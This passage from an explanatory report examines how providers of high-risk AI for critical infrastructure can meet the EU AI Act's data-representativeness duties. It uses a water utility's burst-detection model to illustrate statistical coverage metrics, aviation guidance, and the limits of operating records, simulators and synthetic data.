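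After the sale, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, which the European Commission's *Article 72* page describes as actively and systematically gathering and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This duty fits concept drift best, because drift may show up only in outcomes. A vendor learns of those outcomes only if its customers report bursts and false alarms, and the article provides merely that deployers "may" supply such data. When a valve is closed in response to a warning, even the customer may not know whether the main would have burst. Inspecting the pipe after each closure would help, but it would add expense.

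### Standards and official guidance

Harmonised standards were meant to give providers methods for meeting these duties. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to conform once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. That standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, so the supplier can't use it to judge whether two mild winters are enough.

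The standard that matters most for Article 10 is prEN 18284. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. According to its abstract, on the StandICT.eu page *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the standard will provide metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, the qualities that paragraph 3 requires. The important question for auditors is whether it will set minimum values or only explain how to calculate the metrics, which the abstract does not specify.

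In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, James Davenport (2025), who convenes the drafting group, outlined the draft standard as it stood in June 2025. The standard would cover raw data, labels, the maintenance and eventual retirement of data sets, and their use, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data. This presumably means that test cases should differ in substance from training cases, so randomly dividing minutes of data from the same evening between training and testing would not be enough.

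Davenport also said the group was not standardising the old paragraph 5, on sensitive personal data, because it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, the committee lacked specific knowledge, and there was little earlier work to build on. He asked how one would standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". "Sufficiently representative" poses much the same difficulty, but it is a requirement, so the group can't leave it out.

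The robustness standard is further behind. In December 2025 AESIA still referred to part 2 of prEN 18229 as the future standard for both accuracy and robustness. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, now lists robustness separately as part 5, with a project start date of 4 August 2026. The duties for Annex III systems begin less than sixteen months after that date. The quality-management standard took more than three years from the Commission's request, so providers would be unwise to count on a robustness standard in time.

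The Commission does not appear to have issued guidelines on Article 10 either. The European Union's July regulation calls for guidelines by 1 August 2027, but these concern the overlap with other product laws for Annex I products. Guidance on post-market monitoring, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before a water supplier would need it.

In the meantime, some national authorities have published advice. AESIA's robustness guide came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies work on compliance together with the authorities. The guide isn't binding, and its worked examples, a detector of false reports and a system for promoting employees, don't concern critical infrastructure. But it is clearer than the Act about unfamiliar inputs. Under the guide, a system should stay accurate on inputs that are absent from its training and validation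 data but within the domain set by its intended purpose, and it should be able to detect when it is operating outside that domain. For the town, a hard frost missing from the data would still fall within the domain if the supplier means to use the model all winter, while readings from a network that the model was never designed for would fall outside it.

The guide's data example is a speech recogniser, whose developer should show that the training data are large and diverse enough for it to handle accents, background noise and technical vocabulary. The town's equivalents would be seasons, levels of demand and pump settings. (AESIA covers data governance in a separate guide.) Once a system is in use, the provider should give deployers dashboards of its robustness metrics, and the system should request human supervision when those metrics fall below the documented minimum.

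AESIA also recommends two kinds of robustness check. A local check makes small changes to known cases and checks whether the output stays stable. In the false-report example, the developer randomly replaces 5% of the words in each report. The supplier could similarly shift each pressure reading by the gauge's margin of error. The result holds only near the cases tested, so AESIA also wants providers to verify global properties, which must hold for every input in a specified valid range. AESIA acknowledges that this range is harder to define when individual inputs mean nothing on their own, as with the pixels of a photograph. It is easier to define for the town, because an engineer can state a sensible range for flow, pressure and pump speed. AESIA leaves the choice of metric to the provider, who must base it on the system's purpose and risks.

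## How can "sufficiently representative" be measured?

Article 10 leaves the provider to decide what its data should represent. Once the provider has defined that target in numbers, standard statistics are enough to compare the data with it. Choosing the target and checking combinations of conditions are harder.

People use "representative" loosely for several qualities, including completeness and balance. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a draft guide by engineers from French industry, uses the statistician's definition, under which a sample is representative if it contains a population's key characteristics in similar proportions. If 3% of the hours in which the burst model will run are frosty, about 3% of the data should be too. Completeness only requires frost to appear, both alone and together with other relevant conditions such as peak demand.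 Balance means having similar numbers of examples of each kind. A data set that is half bursts and half ordinary minutes is balanced but not representative, because bursts are rare.

Relevance, the fourth quality, depends on the task. Cappi and colleagues show a set of animal pictures in which every cat sits indoors beside a food bowl and every dog stands outdoors against greenery. A model trained on these pictures to tell cats from dogs could learn to recognise bowls instead. If the task were to detect animals that are eating, the bowls would not be a problem, but the dog pictures would be irrelevant.

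### Which distribution should the data match?

The obvious target is how often each condition will occur in operation. Test data should match these frequencies when it is used to estimate average performance. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of readings at peak demand and on 1% of all others. If peak demand makes up 5% of operation, the model will be wrong on 1.95% of readings, but a test set with only 1% peak demand would give an estimate of 1.19%. Cappi and colleagues therefore want the data used to evaluate performance to match operational proportions. They don't require this of training data, in which developers may over-represent difficult or critical situations, such as an aircraft's take-off and landing.

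Equal coverage gives every condition the same share of the data, so a frosty morning peak counts as much as a mild night. It supports the claim that every condition in the operational design domain (ODD) has been tried, and it helps testers find weaknesses. However, the raw error rate on such data is a poor measure of average performance, and some of the effort goes into conditions that may never occur.

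Under risk weighting, the provider multiplies each condition's frequency by the harm that an error would cause there. This supports the claim that testing has concentrated on the errors that matter most. But someone has to estimate the harm, and they could easily adjust the estimates until the existing data looked adequate.

A provider can use all three. The town's supplier could weight its training data by risk, keep operational proportions in its main test set, and build a second test set with equal coverage.

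In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose an order of preference for sources of operational frequencies. Developers should use representative real-world data if they exist. Failing that, they should use reference simulations, then a physically motivated assumption such as a normal distribution, and then expert judgement or existing standards. If none is available, they should flag the variable as undefined. In every case they should record the source and the reasoning.

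The town could easily go wrong at the first step, because its best real-world data come from the same two mild winters it used to train the model. If it derived the target from those data, the training data would match the target even if they were unrepresentative. Thirty years of local weather records would give a better estimate of the share of frosty hours and would show that the training data contain too few of them.

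### From target shares to a score

Suppose the supplier divides demand into four bins. The data have too much low demand and too little high and peak demand:

| | Low | Medium | High | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target share (p) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share in the data (q) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The **chi-squared test** compares the number of readings in each bin, O, with the number expected under the target. For n readings in total,

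χ² = Σ (O − np)² / (np)

If the readings were independent draws from the target distribution, χ² with four bins would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so by convention a higher value means rejecting the data. A hundred readings in the town's proportions give χ² = 10.0, so they are rejected. The test also needs an expected count of about five or more in every bin, which 100 readings barely provide for peak demand.

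But χ² grows in proportion to n. If the shares in the town's million-odd readings were 0.402 for low demand and 0.348 for medium demand, and exactly right for the rest, χ² would be about 22.5, and the supplier would have to reject the data over a difference of 0.2 percentage points. The test is designed to detect any difference, and with enough data it nearly always will. Minute-by-minute readings also violate the test's assumption of independence, since demand at 8:01 is almost the same as at 8:00.

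The **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** measures the size of the mismatch instead:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For the town, the four terms are −0.089, −0.029, 0.120 and 0.080, which add up to 0.082. The order of P and Q matters. With the target first, as here, the divergence increases sharply when the data lack conditions that the target contains.

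**Cramér's V**, in the form that Stefani and colleagues give, removes the sample size from χ²:

V = √(χ² / n)

For the town this is √0.100, or about 0.32. Stefani and colleagues propose these bands for the two measures:

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
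| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The town's data are therefore "good" by one measure and "poor" by the other. The bands are engineering proposals, not regulatory limits. The most useful fact for an engineer is that the data contain only a fifth of the peak demand they should, and neither rating shows it, because both measures add up contributions from all bins and KL weights the peak shortfall by its target share of 5%. It would help if suppliers also reported the ratio q/p for every bin next to the summary score.

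The two measures also differ when a condition is missing entirely. If the last 1% of peak readings were replaced by low-demand readings, KL would strictly be infinite, because q would be zero. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by assigning each empty bin a share of one in a million. KL then rises from 0.08 to 0.53, a "fail", while V rises only from 0.32 to 0.35. KL is therefore better at flagging a missing condition, but its value now depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

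The choice of bins also affects the result. If the supplier merged high and peak demand into one bin, KL would fall to 0.07 and the fivefold shortfall would appear twofold.

The choice of target can matter more than any of this. Suppose an error does twice as much harm at high demand as at low or medium demand, and four times as much at peak. The same data then score as follows against the three targets:

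| Target | Low | Medium | High | Peak | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational frequencies | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 (good) |
| Equal coverage | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 (fail) |
| Risk weighting | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.44 (poor) |

### What aviation asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most developed requirements of this kind, though they don't bind a water supplier. They appear in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers AI that assists people or works together with them. The guidance consists of numbered objectives, with "anticipated means of compliance" that suggest how to meet them. Stefani and colleagues connect four of these objectives to data coverage:

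- **DA-04** requires the applicant to write down data quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness and representativeness.
- **DM-07** concerns checking the data against those requirements. One of its means of compliance, DM-07-2, treats data as representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the input space. It names the chi-squared test among suitable methods.
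- **DM-08** requires confirmation that the test data cover the whole ODD with the "necessary" completeness and representativeness.
- **LM-16** anticipates that testing will cover pairs of operating conditions.

EASA sets no numerical threshold, so "necessary" is as open to interpretation as the AI Act's "sufficiently". Unlike the AI Act, however, EASA requires applicants to prescribe a distribution, which auditors can check the data against.

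The guidance also covers moving a model to a new place, such as from one airport to another. EASA expects the data quality requirements to stay the same but wants new data wherever operating conditions differ, and DM-08 and LM-16 always apply again. For the burst model trained in a flat town, that would mean collecting readings in the hilly town and repeating the checks. When an applicant buys a finished model, the data objectives apply to a test set that the applicant must assemble.

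Binding rules are in preparation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to the news report *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA made this proposal in November 2025 and plans a second one for 2026 to adapt the general framework to the separate branches of aviation.

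### Two attempts to apply the objectives

An early practical trial was ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which reported in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* page, its test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. Stefani and colleagues report that, to check representativeness, the researchers compared the recorded duration of each flight phase with the normal distribution the ODD prescribed for it, mainly by chi-squared test.

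The chi-squared test gave only a pass or fail result, and the ForMuLA researchers reported difficulties with it. It could reject data that visually matched the target. A different significance level could reverse the result, but the choice of level then needed its own justification. Some bins also had too few expected readings for the test to be reliable. These problems arose with a small data set, and the later German study found that the test has worse problems with a large one.

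That study used data from simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 1.97 million rows for a vertical collision-avoidance system and the same number for a horizontal one. Both systems are simplified, experimental neural networks that tell a pilot how to avoid the other aircraft. The researchers had generated the data for earlier experiments, without trying to make it representative. They set the targets by expert judgement.

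They first tried the chi-squared test on the time left until the aircraft are closest. This variable should be easy, since simulations recorded at a fixed rate produce an almost uniform distribution, which was also the target. Yet the p-value, the probability of so large a mismatch arising by chance, was many orders of magnitude below the usual 0.05 for every number of bins they tried. They gave up the test and reported KL and V instead:

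| System and variable | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Vertical: own climb or descent rate | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
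| Horizontal: bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Relative altitude shows most clearly that data can fill the bins without being representative. Nearly 90% of its bins contain data, but most of the readings lie within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target spreads them over a range of 2,800 feet above and below. The researchers first require every bin to contain at least one reading, and only then consider KL and V.

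The score of 1.04 may still be due more to a poorly chosen target than to poor data. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, and that the broad normal distribution was only an assumption. Surveillance records of real flights would give a better target.

The disagreement between KL and V is also less informative than it looks, because the published values of V don't fit the published formula. When a mismatch is small, χ²/n is about twice the KL divergence. For the distance to the other aircraft, KL is 0.0236, so V should be about 0.22, but the table has 0.0212. Most of the values fit another version of V, which also divides by the number of bins minus one:

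V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

where k is the number of bins. With 100 bins, this makes V about ten times smaller, while the rating bands stay the same. If the values for altitude, climb rate and bearing come from this version, the printed formula would give about 1.7, 2.3 and 2.8, and all three variables would fail by both measures.

The researchers instead attribute the disagreement on these three variables to empty bins, which inflate KL. Empty bins can't be the main reason for bearing, because more than 99% of its bins contain data and an empty bin adds only about 0.09 to KL when the target is uniform over 100 bins. For the town, the second version gives a V of 0.18, which would move the demand data from "poor" to "good" with the same readings. Anyone who adopts the bands should state which formula they use.

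### Gaps between variables

Each score so far measures one variable at a time. Suppose half of the town's hours should be cold and half warm, with demand high in half of the hours and low in the other half. If the data contain only cold hours with low demand and warm hours with high demand, each variable matches its target exactly and both KL divergences are zero. But the data have no cold hours with high demand, which may be when the pipes are under the most stress. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires verification evidence to cover the relevant dimensions of variability "and combinations thereof".

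In a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured how large such gaps can be. They divided the vertical system's relative altitude into 100 bins, its own climb rate into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 192,000 combinations. The 1.97 million rows filled 6,455 of them, or 3.36%.

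Not every empty combination matters. The researchers removed those that cannot lead to a near collision, using the aircraft's maximum climb rate of 3,200 feet per minute. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is

h_max = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

With ten seconds left, for example, that is about 630 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. The data covered 2.62% of the remaining 76,416 combinations. The list of uncovered combinations is probably the method's most useful product, since a developer can turn each one into a new test scenario.

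The paper says that removing about 60% of the combinations, which left 76,416, preserved everything relevant to safety. But an earlier step had already reduced the total from 55,296,000 to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. A system that passed on all 76,416 combinations would still be untested against an aircraft that climbs or descends.

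The town could use physical limits in the same way, because a pump at half speed cannot deliver its full rated flow. It should be more careful about removing combinations that are merely unlikely. Full pump speed with almost no flow, the sign of a valve left shut, is rare but worth testing. Stefani and colleagues allow combinations to be removed for being unlikely only if the certification authority accepts the removal.

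The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Three variables with ten bins each make 1,000 combinations, which a million readings might well fill, but six variables make a million combinations. A common compromise is to check only pairs of variables, which LM-16 appears to support. Six variables have 15 pairs, so there are 1,500 pairs of bins to fill. This check can still miss a gap that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as frost, peak demand and a pump at full speed.

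If the data must match how often conditions occur in operation, the supplier also needs to know how often they occur together. Statisticians can estimate this with copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on one another separately from how each is distributed. Stefani and colleagues point out that copulas don't reduce the number of combinations, so they help little when the data must cover every combination, however unlikely.

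Other measures do without bins and treat each reading as a point in space. The companion paper summarises work by Hirschle and colleagues from 2024 on three of them:

- The **convex hull** is the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points, and coverage is the share of the ODD inside it. A large gap in the middle counts as covered. If the town had readings from only its coldest and its hottest days, the hull would include the whole spring. The hull is also hard to compute with many variables.
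- The **hypersphere** measure draws a ball of fixed radius around every point and counts the space inside the balls as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius, and coverage can even exceed 100%.
- **Kernel density estimation** replaces every point with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps up. Where the total is low, data are scarce. Hirschle and colleagues found this the most promising for larger numbers of variables, and it shows where the gaps are. The user still has to choose the width of the bumps, and wide bumps can hide a gap.

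None of these measures shows that the model is right on the inputs the data covers. In the companion paper, a combination of bins counts as covered once it contains a single reading, and Stefani and colleagues call such coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Images and long sensor series

A camera at a road junction produces millions of pixel values, and no one can prescribe a sensible distribution for a single pixel. The usual remedy is to describe each image by a few meaningful properties and measure those instead. Cappi and colleagues list the brightness, the weather, the viewing angle, the distance to the object, how much of it is hidden, how many pixels it occupies, and the camera's settings. A road operator can label its images with these properties and then apply KL, V or a table of combinations as before. Labelling takes effort, and it reveals gaps only in the listed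 properties.

Long sensor series pose the same problem. If the burst model read the past hour instead of the latest minute, each input would have 180 numbers, and ten bins for each would give 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. ForMuLA's use of phase durations suggests a solution, reducing each series to a few quantities with a physical meaning. Context can be added to these quantities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which includes Collins Aerospace's remaining-life networks among its benchmarks, mentions the flight phase, the mission and the environment as possible further inputs. For the town, the summary might consist of the lowest flow at night, the height of the morning peak, the steepest drop in pressure and the air temperature. But a summary can omit important differences, since two hours can have the same steepest drop even if the pressure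 recovers in one and keeps falling in the other.

Developers can also measure coverage inside the model. A neural network turns each input into a list of internal values, called the input's latent representation, and developers can look for sparse regions in the space of these values. Stefani and colleagues see this as a complement to measuring coverage of the operating conditions, because very different inputs can be close together in the latent space and similar inputs far apart. But the network learned to represent inputs from the same incomplete data. A network trained without examples of frost may place a frosty morning beside a mild one, in which case the latent space would show no gap.

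## Where can data on rare, dangerous and changing conditions come from?

Once the town's supplier finds that its data lack examples of hard frost, or of a pump running at full speed with almost no flow, it has to get some. Waiting for these conditions to occur on the network is slow, and some conditions leave no usable data even when they occur.

### Why operating records fall short

Dangerous conditions are rare in a well-run plant. Three-phase faults, which short-circuit all three conductors of a power line, cause the most severe grid disruptions, but *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection* (2025) puts them at 5% of grid faults. The library of real grid disturbances that Wu, Lee and Chen considered in *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) held only 30 events, too few to set an alarm threshold reliably.

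Operators also step in before equipment fails. Factories replace bearings early, as Wu and colleagues point out, so the record stops just when the instability would begin. Electricity demand data have a similar gap. Before Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the Texas grid operator ERCOT (2026) forecast a possible peak of about 84,500 megawatts (MW) if nobody reduced consumption. Several types of large customer did reduce it, so nobody could observe what demand would have been otherwise, and ERCOT had to estimate the reductions afterwards.

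The effect on a model's training data can be large. Suppose a suspicious pressure pattern appears 40 times in the town over several years, and 20 of those cases would end in a burst without intervention. Controllers close the valve in the 30 cases that look worst, which include 18 of the 20. The record then shows two bursts in 40 cases, or 5%, when the true risk is 50%. Deleting the 30 interventions still leaves too low a figure, two bursts in ten cases, or 20%, because the controllers picked out the dangerous ones. The supplier should label the 30 cases "outcome unknown" and inspect as many of the pipes as it can afford to. Ignoring some warnings at random would give less biased data, but it would be too dangerous with a main under a street.

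The plant also changes. For *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System*, Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) received about 366 snapshots of a US utility's grid, taken over six months. Maintenance and switching had changed the network's layout so often that only about 70 came from the layout and period they needed. A new pressure gauge would split the town's record in a similar way, since its readings may have a different offset from the old one's.

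New equipment can change what a familiar reading means. On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. Spain lost its entire national load of 25,638 MW in a cascade of about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published an expert panel's final report on the blackout. The report attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections, but does not list AI as one of them.

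The panel's most important finding for training data is that many solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, shut down because of overvoltage at certain times that day. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that small installations are sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission network stays within its limits. A model trained on records from before rooftop solar became common could have learned that a transmission voltage within those limits is harmless. Once enough inverters are connected, the same voltage can precede a sudden loss of generation, and this change in the relationship between input and outcome is called concept drift.

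### What a sudden change does to a forecast

The best-measured examples come from electricity demand forecasts, although these may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class when separate systems keep the grid safe. The 2020 lockdowns are especially useful because they changed people's behaviour within days without changing the grid's equipment.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, worked at the electricity company EDF. They trained a standard model on French data from 2012 to August 2019, using the calendar, the temperature, and demand on the previous day and in the previous week. They then compared it with several ways of updating it. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand:

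| Forecast | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Continuously updated | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Continuously updated, with a break entered by hand | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on French lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjusted with Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted combination | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

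The standard model's error more than tripled, and experts had to correct its forecasts. The better updating methods removed over half of the extra error in the first month and restored close to normal accuracy from mid-April. The continuously updated model adapted much faster when the researchers entered a break at the start of the lockdown, which let its parameters change abruptly. In operation, someone would have to recognise the break and enter it. The study also used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in real use would have been somewhat larger.

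The weighted combination included a crude model that treated every day as a Saturday. That model was poor by itself, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but its predictions were too low while the others' were too high. Adding it reduced the combined error for that month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

Electricity demand doesn't necessarily return to its old pattern after a shock. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues found in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) that the load of a building complex in Melbourne did not fully revert when the first lockdown ended. Assuming that a change will last can also lead to poor forecasts. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024), one type of model projected the low demand of spring 2020 forward, and its forecasts stayed unrealistically low for much of the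 following year. The researchers marked the lockdown weeks with a separate variable but still found the break hard to represent.

Evidence from extreme weather is less consistent. Before Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, one US grid operator's day-ahead forecast was too low by as much as 11.6%, according to Power Magazine. Forecasts for Winter Storm Fern were too high. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, expected demand to exceed its all-time winter record, but demand stayed below 140 gigawatts, according to its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026). The data company FactSet found that peak forecasts by PJM and two other large operators were 5% to 12% above actual demand. PJM's average hourly error for January as a whole was only 1.73%, according to Smith and Kimmel (2026) in *System Operations Report*.

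Some of the forecast error during Fern had causes other than unfamiliar conditions. PJM suggested that the temperature forecasts had been much too cold, and if so, even a perfect demand model would have been wrong. ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) mentions increased cloud cover, and FactSet notes that operators have reason to forecast high, because a shortage is worse than a surplus. Still, adding a fixed margin after Elliott would have made an operator's forecasts for Fern worse.

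### Longer records and other networks' records

A longer record is more likely to include rare conditions. If one winter in eight brings a hard frost, and winters are independent, a two-year record has a 77% chance of containing no hard frost. Ten years of data reduce that chance to 26%, and thirty years to 2%. But much of a thirty-year record would describe pipes and gauges that have since been replaced, and households whose habits have changed. The supplier could use the old years to learn how frost affects the pipes that are still in the ground, and only recent years to learn about demand. It would need maintenance records that go back as far as the readings, which it may not have.

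Pooling data from several networks provides more examples of rare events without waiting for them to recur, but the benefit can be temporary. Obst and colleagues tried a version of this by using data from Italy, which locked down a week before France, to adjust a model of French electricity demand. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the adjusted model had a typical error of 1,984 MW, against 3,005 MW for the standard model. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and the adjusted model later became less accurate than the standard one.

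*GENCO* (2026), a neural network that calculates how power flows through a grid, supports the same conclusion with simulated grids. Its developers trained it on 100 small grids and then applied it to a new one. They measured error as the power imbalance, which is the mismatch between the power entering and leaving each point of the grid in the calculated answer. Without any data from the new grid, *GENCO*'s average imbalance was 11.07 MW, compared with 2.30 MW for a simplified conventional calculation. With 1,000 examples from the new grid, it fell to 1.93 MW, while a neural network trained on those examples alone reached 3.81 MW. With 250,000 examples from the new grid, the neural network trained on them alone did better than *GENCO*.

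A pooled data set can also contain less information than its size suggests. Wu and colleagues used 500 grid events from 13 US data providers. One provider contributed 113 of them, but identical template entries gave all 113 the same severity score, so the labels were unreliable. Only two providers had severe events in the test data, and the model detected all of one provider's and 64% of the other's. Its overall accuracy was above 90%, largely because the other providers' events were easy to classify, as none were severe.

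### Deliberate tests

Engineers can also create the conditions they need. The town could open a hydrant on a frosty night or at peak demand and record how flow and pressure respond. This test uses water and staff time, and it imitates only the burst itself, while the model has to detect the minutes before a burst, when a crack is growing. The supplier could pressurise old pipe sections in a test yard until they failed, though they would not have frozen soil pressing on them.

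Laboratory data can also make a model look more accurate than it is if the tests cover too few conditions. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) re-examined a pressure-based leak detector with a reported accuracy of 100%. The original training data had included every operating condition in the test. When the researchers used the same sensors and raw observations but withheld whole conditions from training, accuracy fell to 50.9% on the nine original conditions and 59.1% on a larger set of 15. A supplier with a limited budget for hydrant tests should probably run a few at each of many combinations of season, demand and pump speed, rather than hundreds on a single day.

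### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator can model a rare event, such as a water main bursting in January, as often as needed. A simulator that operators keep updated with measurements from a particular installation is often called a digital twin. The main drawback of simulated data is that a model may learn the simulator's errors along with the physics.

Two studies from 2026 measured this on real grids. Moshtagh and colleagues trained a network to estimate the voltage at 1,493 points of the US utility's grid from sensors at about 133 of them. GENCO's developers trained a version on simulated data for the Hydro-Québec grid in Canada and then tested it on the operator's own data:

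| | Simulated test data | Real data, simulated training only | Real data after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US utility: error in voltage angle | 0.041° | 0.851° | 0.177° |
| US utility: error in voltage magnitude | 0.202% | 0.396% | 0.083% |
| Hydro-Québec: power imbalance | 1.1 MW | poor | 3.36 MW |

At the US utility, the angle error grew about twentyfold from simulation to the field and exceeded the 0.573° limit that the researchers derive from an industry standard. The voltage magnitude error stayed well within the corresponding 1% limit. The field test covered only five minutes of one August afternoon, so it is weak evidence about other times.

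The adapted figures for the utility are less impressive than they look, because a model that ignored its inputs and always returned the operator's 2:30 p.m. snapshot would have scored very well. The researchers generated new training data by varying the loads by about 5% around that snapshot. The comparison across all 1,493 points also relies on it, because most of the grid has no sensors that could supply true values.

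Adaptation at Hydro-Québec used 15,000 real examples, close to a year of data at half-hour intervals. Simulation clearly helped, because a network trained on the real examples alone had an imbalance of 21.1 MW. The simplified conventional calculation had an imbalance of 2.89 MW on the simulated data and 2.90 MW on the real data. The neural network was more than twice as accurate as this calculation in simulation, but it lost that lead on the real data, even after adaptation. It still provides voltage magnitudes, which the simplified calculation omits.

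A model can lose accuracy even when it moves from one simulator to another. In *SafePowerGraph-HIL* (2025), a grid model's error measure for voltages rose from 0.0006 to 2.06 when the researchers switched from the training simulator to a real-time one. Fine-tuning on data from the second simulator reduced the error by only 13%.

Water researchers have less real data to test on. Simulated data sets dominate the field, according to *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), and the leak-detection benchmark BattLeDIM is entirely simulated. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) describes how BattLeDIM's organisers gave competitors a model of a network and generated the "real" readings from a copy with different demand patterns and pipe parameters. A good score shows that a detector can handle the differences the organisers thought of. Even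 records of real leaks may lack sensor readings. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) had to use simulated pressures and flows for a city's recorded leaks because no sensor data existed for them.

One exception is *Generalized hydraulic neural operators turbocharging sewer digital twins* (2026), which trained a sewer model only on simulated pipes with simple wave-shaped inflows, then tested it on measured water levels and flows in three real pipes. The test required calibrating the roughness of each real pipe first, so a supplier adopting the method would still need some local measurements.

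Simulators also become outdated. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, describe how new inverters and large data centres make real grids behave differently from their operators' models. In their example with 20 simulated generators, disturbances die out within about three seconds if damping is strong. With weaker damping and looser connections between the generators, oscillations last well beyond eight seconds, which an operator would not expect if their simulator assumed the stronger damping.

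Their remedy keeps the simulator and trains a neural network on its errors:

corrected next state = simulated next state + learned correction

When the grid changes again, the researchers retrain only the last part of the network on a few new events, mixed with old ones so that the network doesn't lose what it learned before. This could help operators who can't tell which part of their simulator is wrong. But so far, the researchers have only tested the method with a second simulation in place of the real grid.

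Users also can't learn from a simulator how often a fault occurs. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated events for grid protection, states that it establishes neither performance on field measurements nor the frequency of events in operation. Even if the supplier simulated every burst, it would have to take the frequency of bursts from repair records.

### Synthetic data and oversampling

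Synthetic data can also come from a statistical model of existing data. Hodge and colleagues review generative models that produce new examples near the edge of a data set, where collecting real ones is expensive or impossible. But a model trained on data from two mild winters has no information about frozen soil. Generated examples are more credible when they fill gaps between known conditions than when they extend the data beyond them.

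Moshtagh and colleagues' training data illustrate the limits of simulation. They estimated how each load on the grid varies across the roughly 70 snapshots, drew new loads from those distributions, and calculated the resulting voltages for 25,000 cases. All the snapshots came from 2:00 or 2:30 p.m. between mid-July and mid-August, so the simulated cases include no winter nights. Drawing each load separately can also miss combinations that are common in reality. If five loads always reach their highest tenth at the same time, on hot afternoons, all five are high 10% of the time, but independent draws would produce that combination only about once in 100,000 cases.

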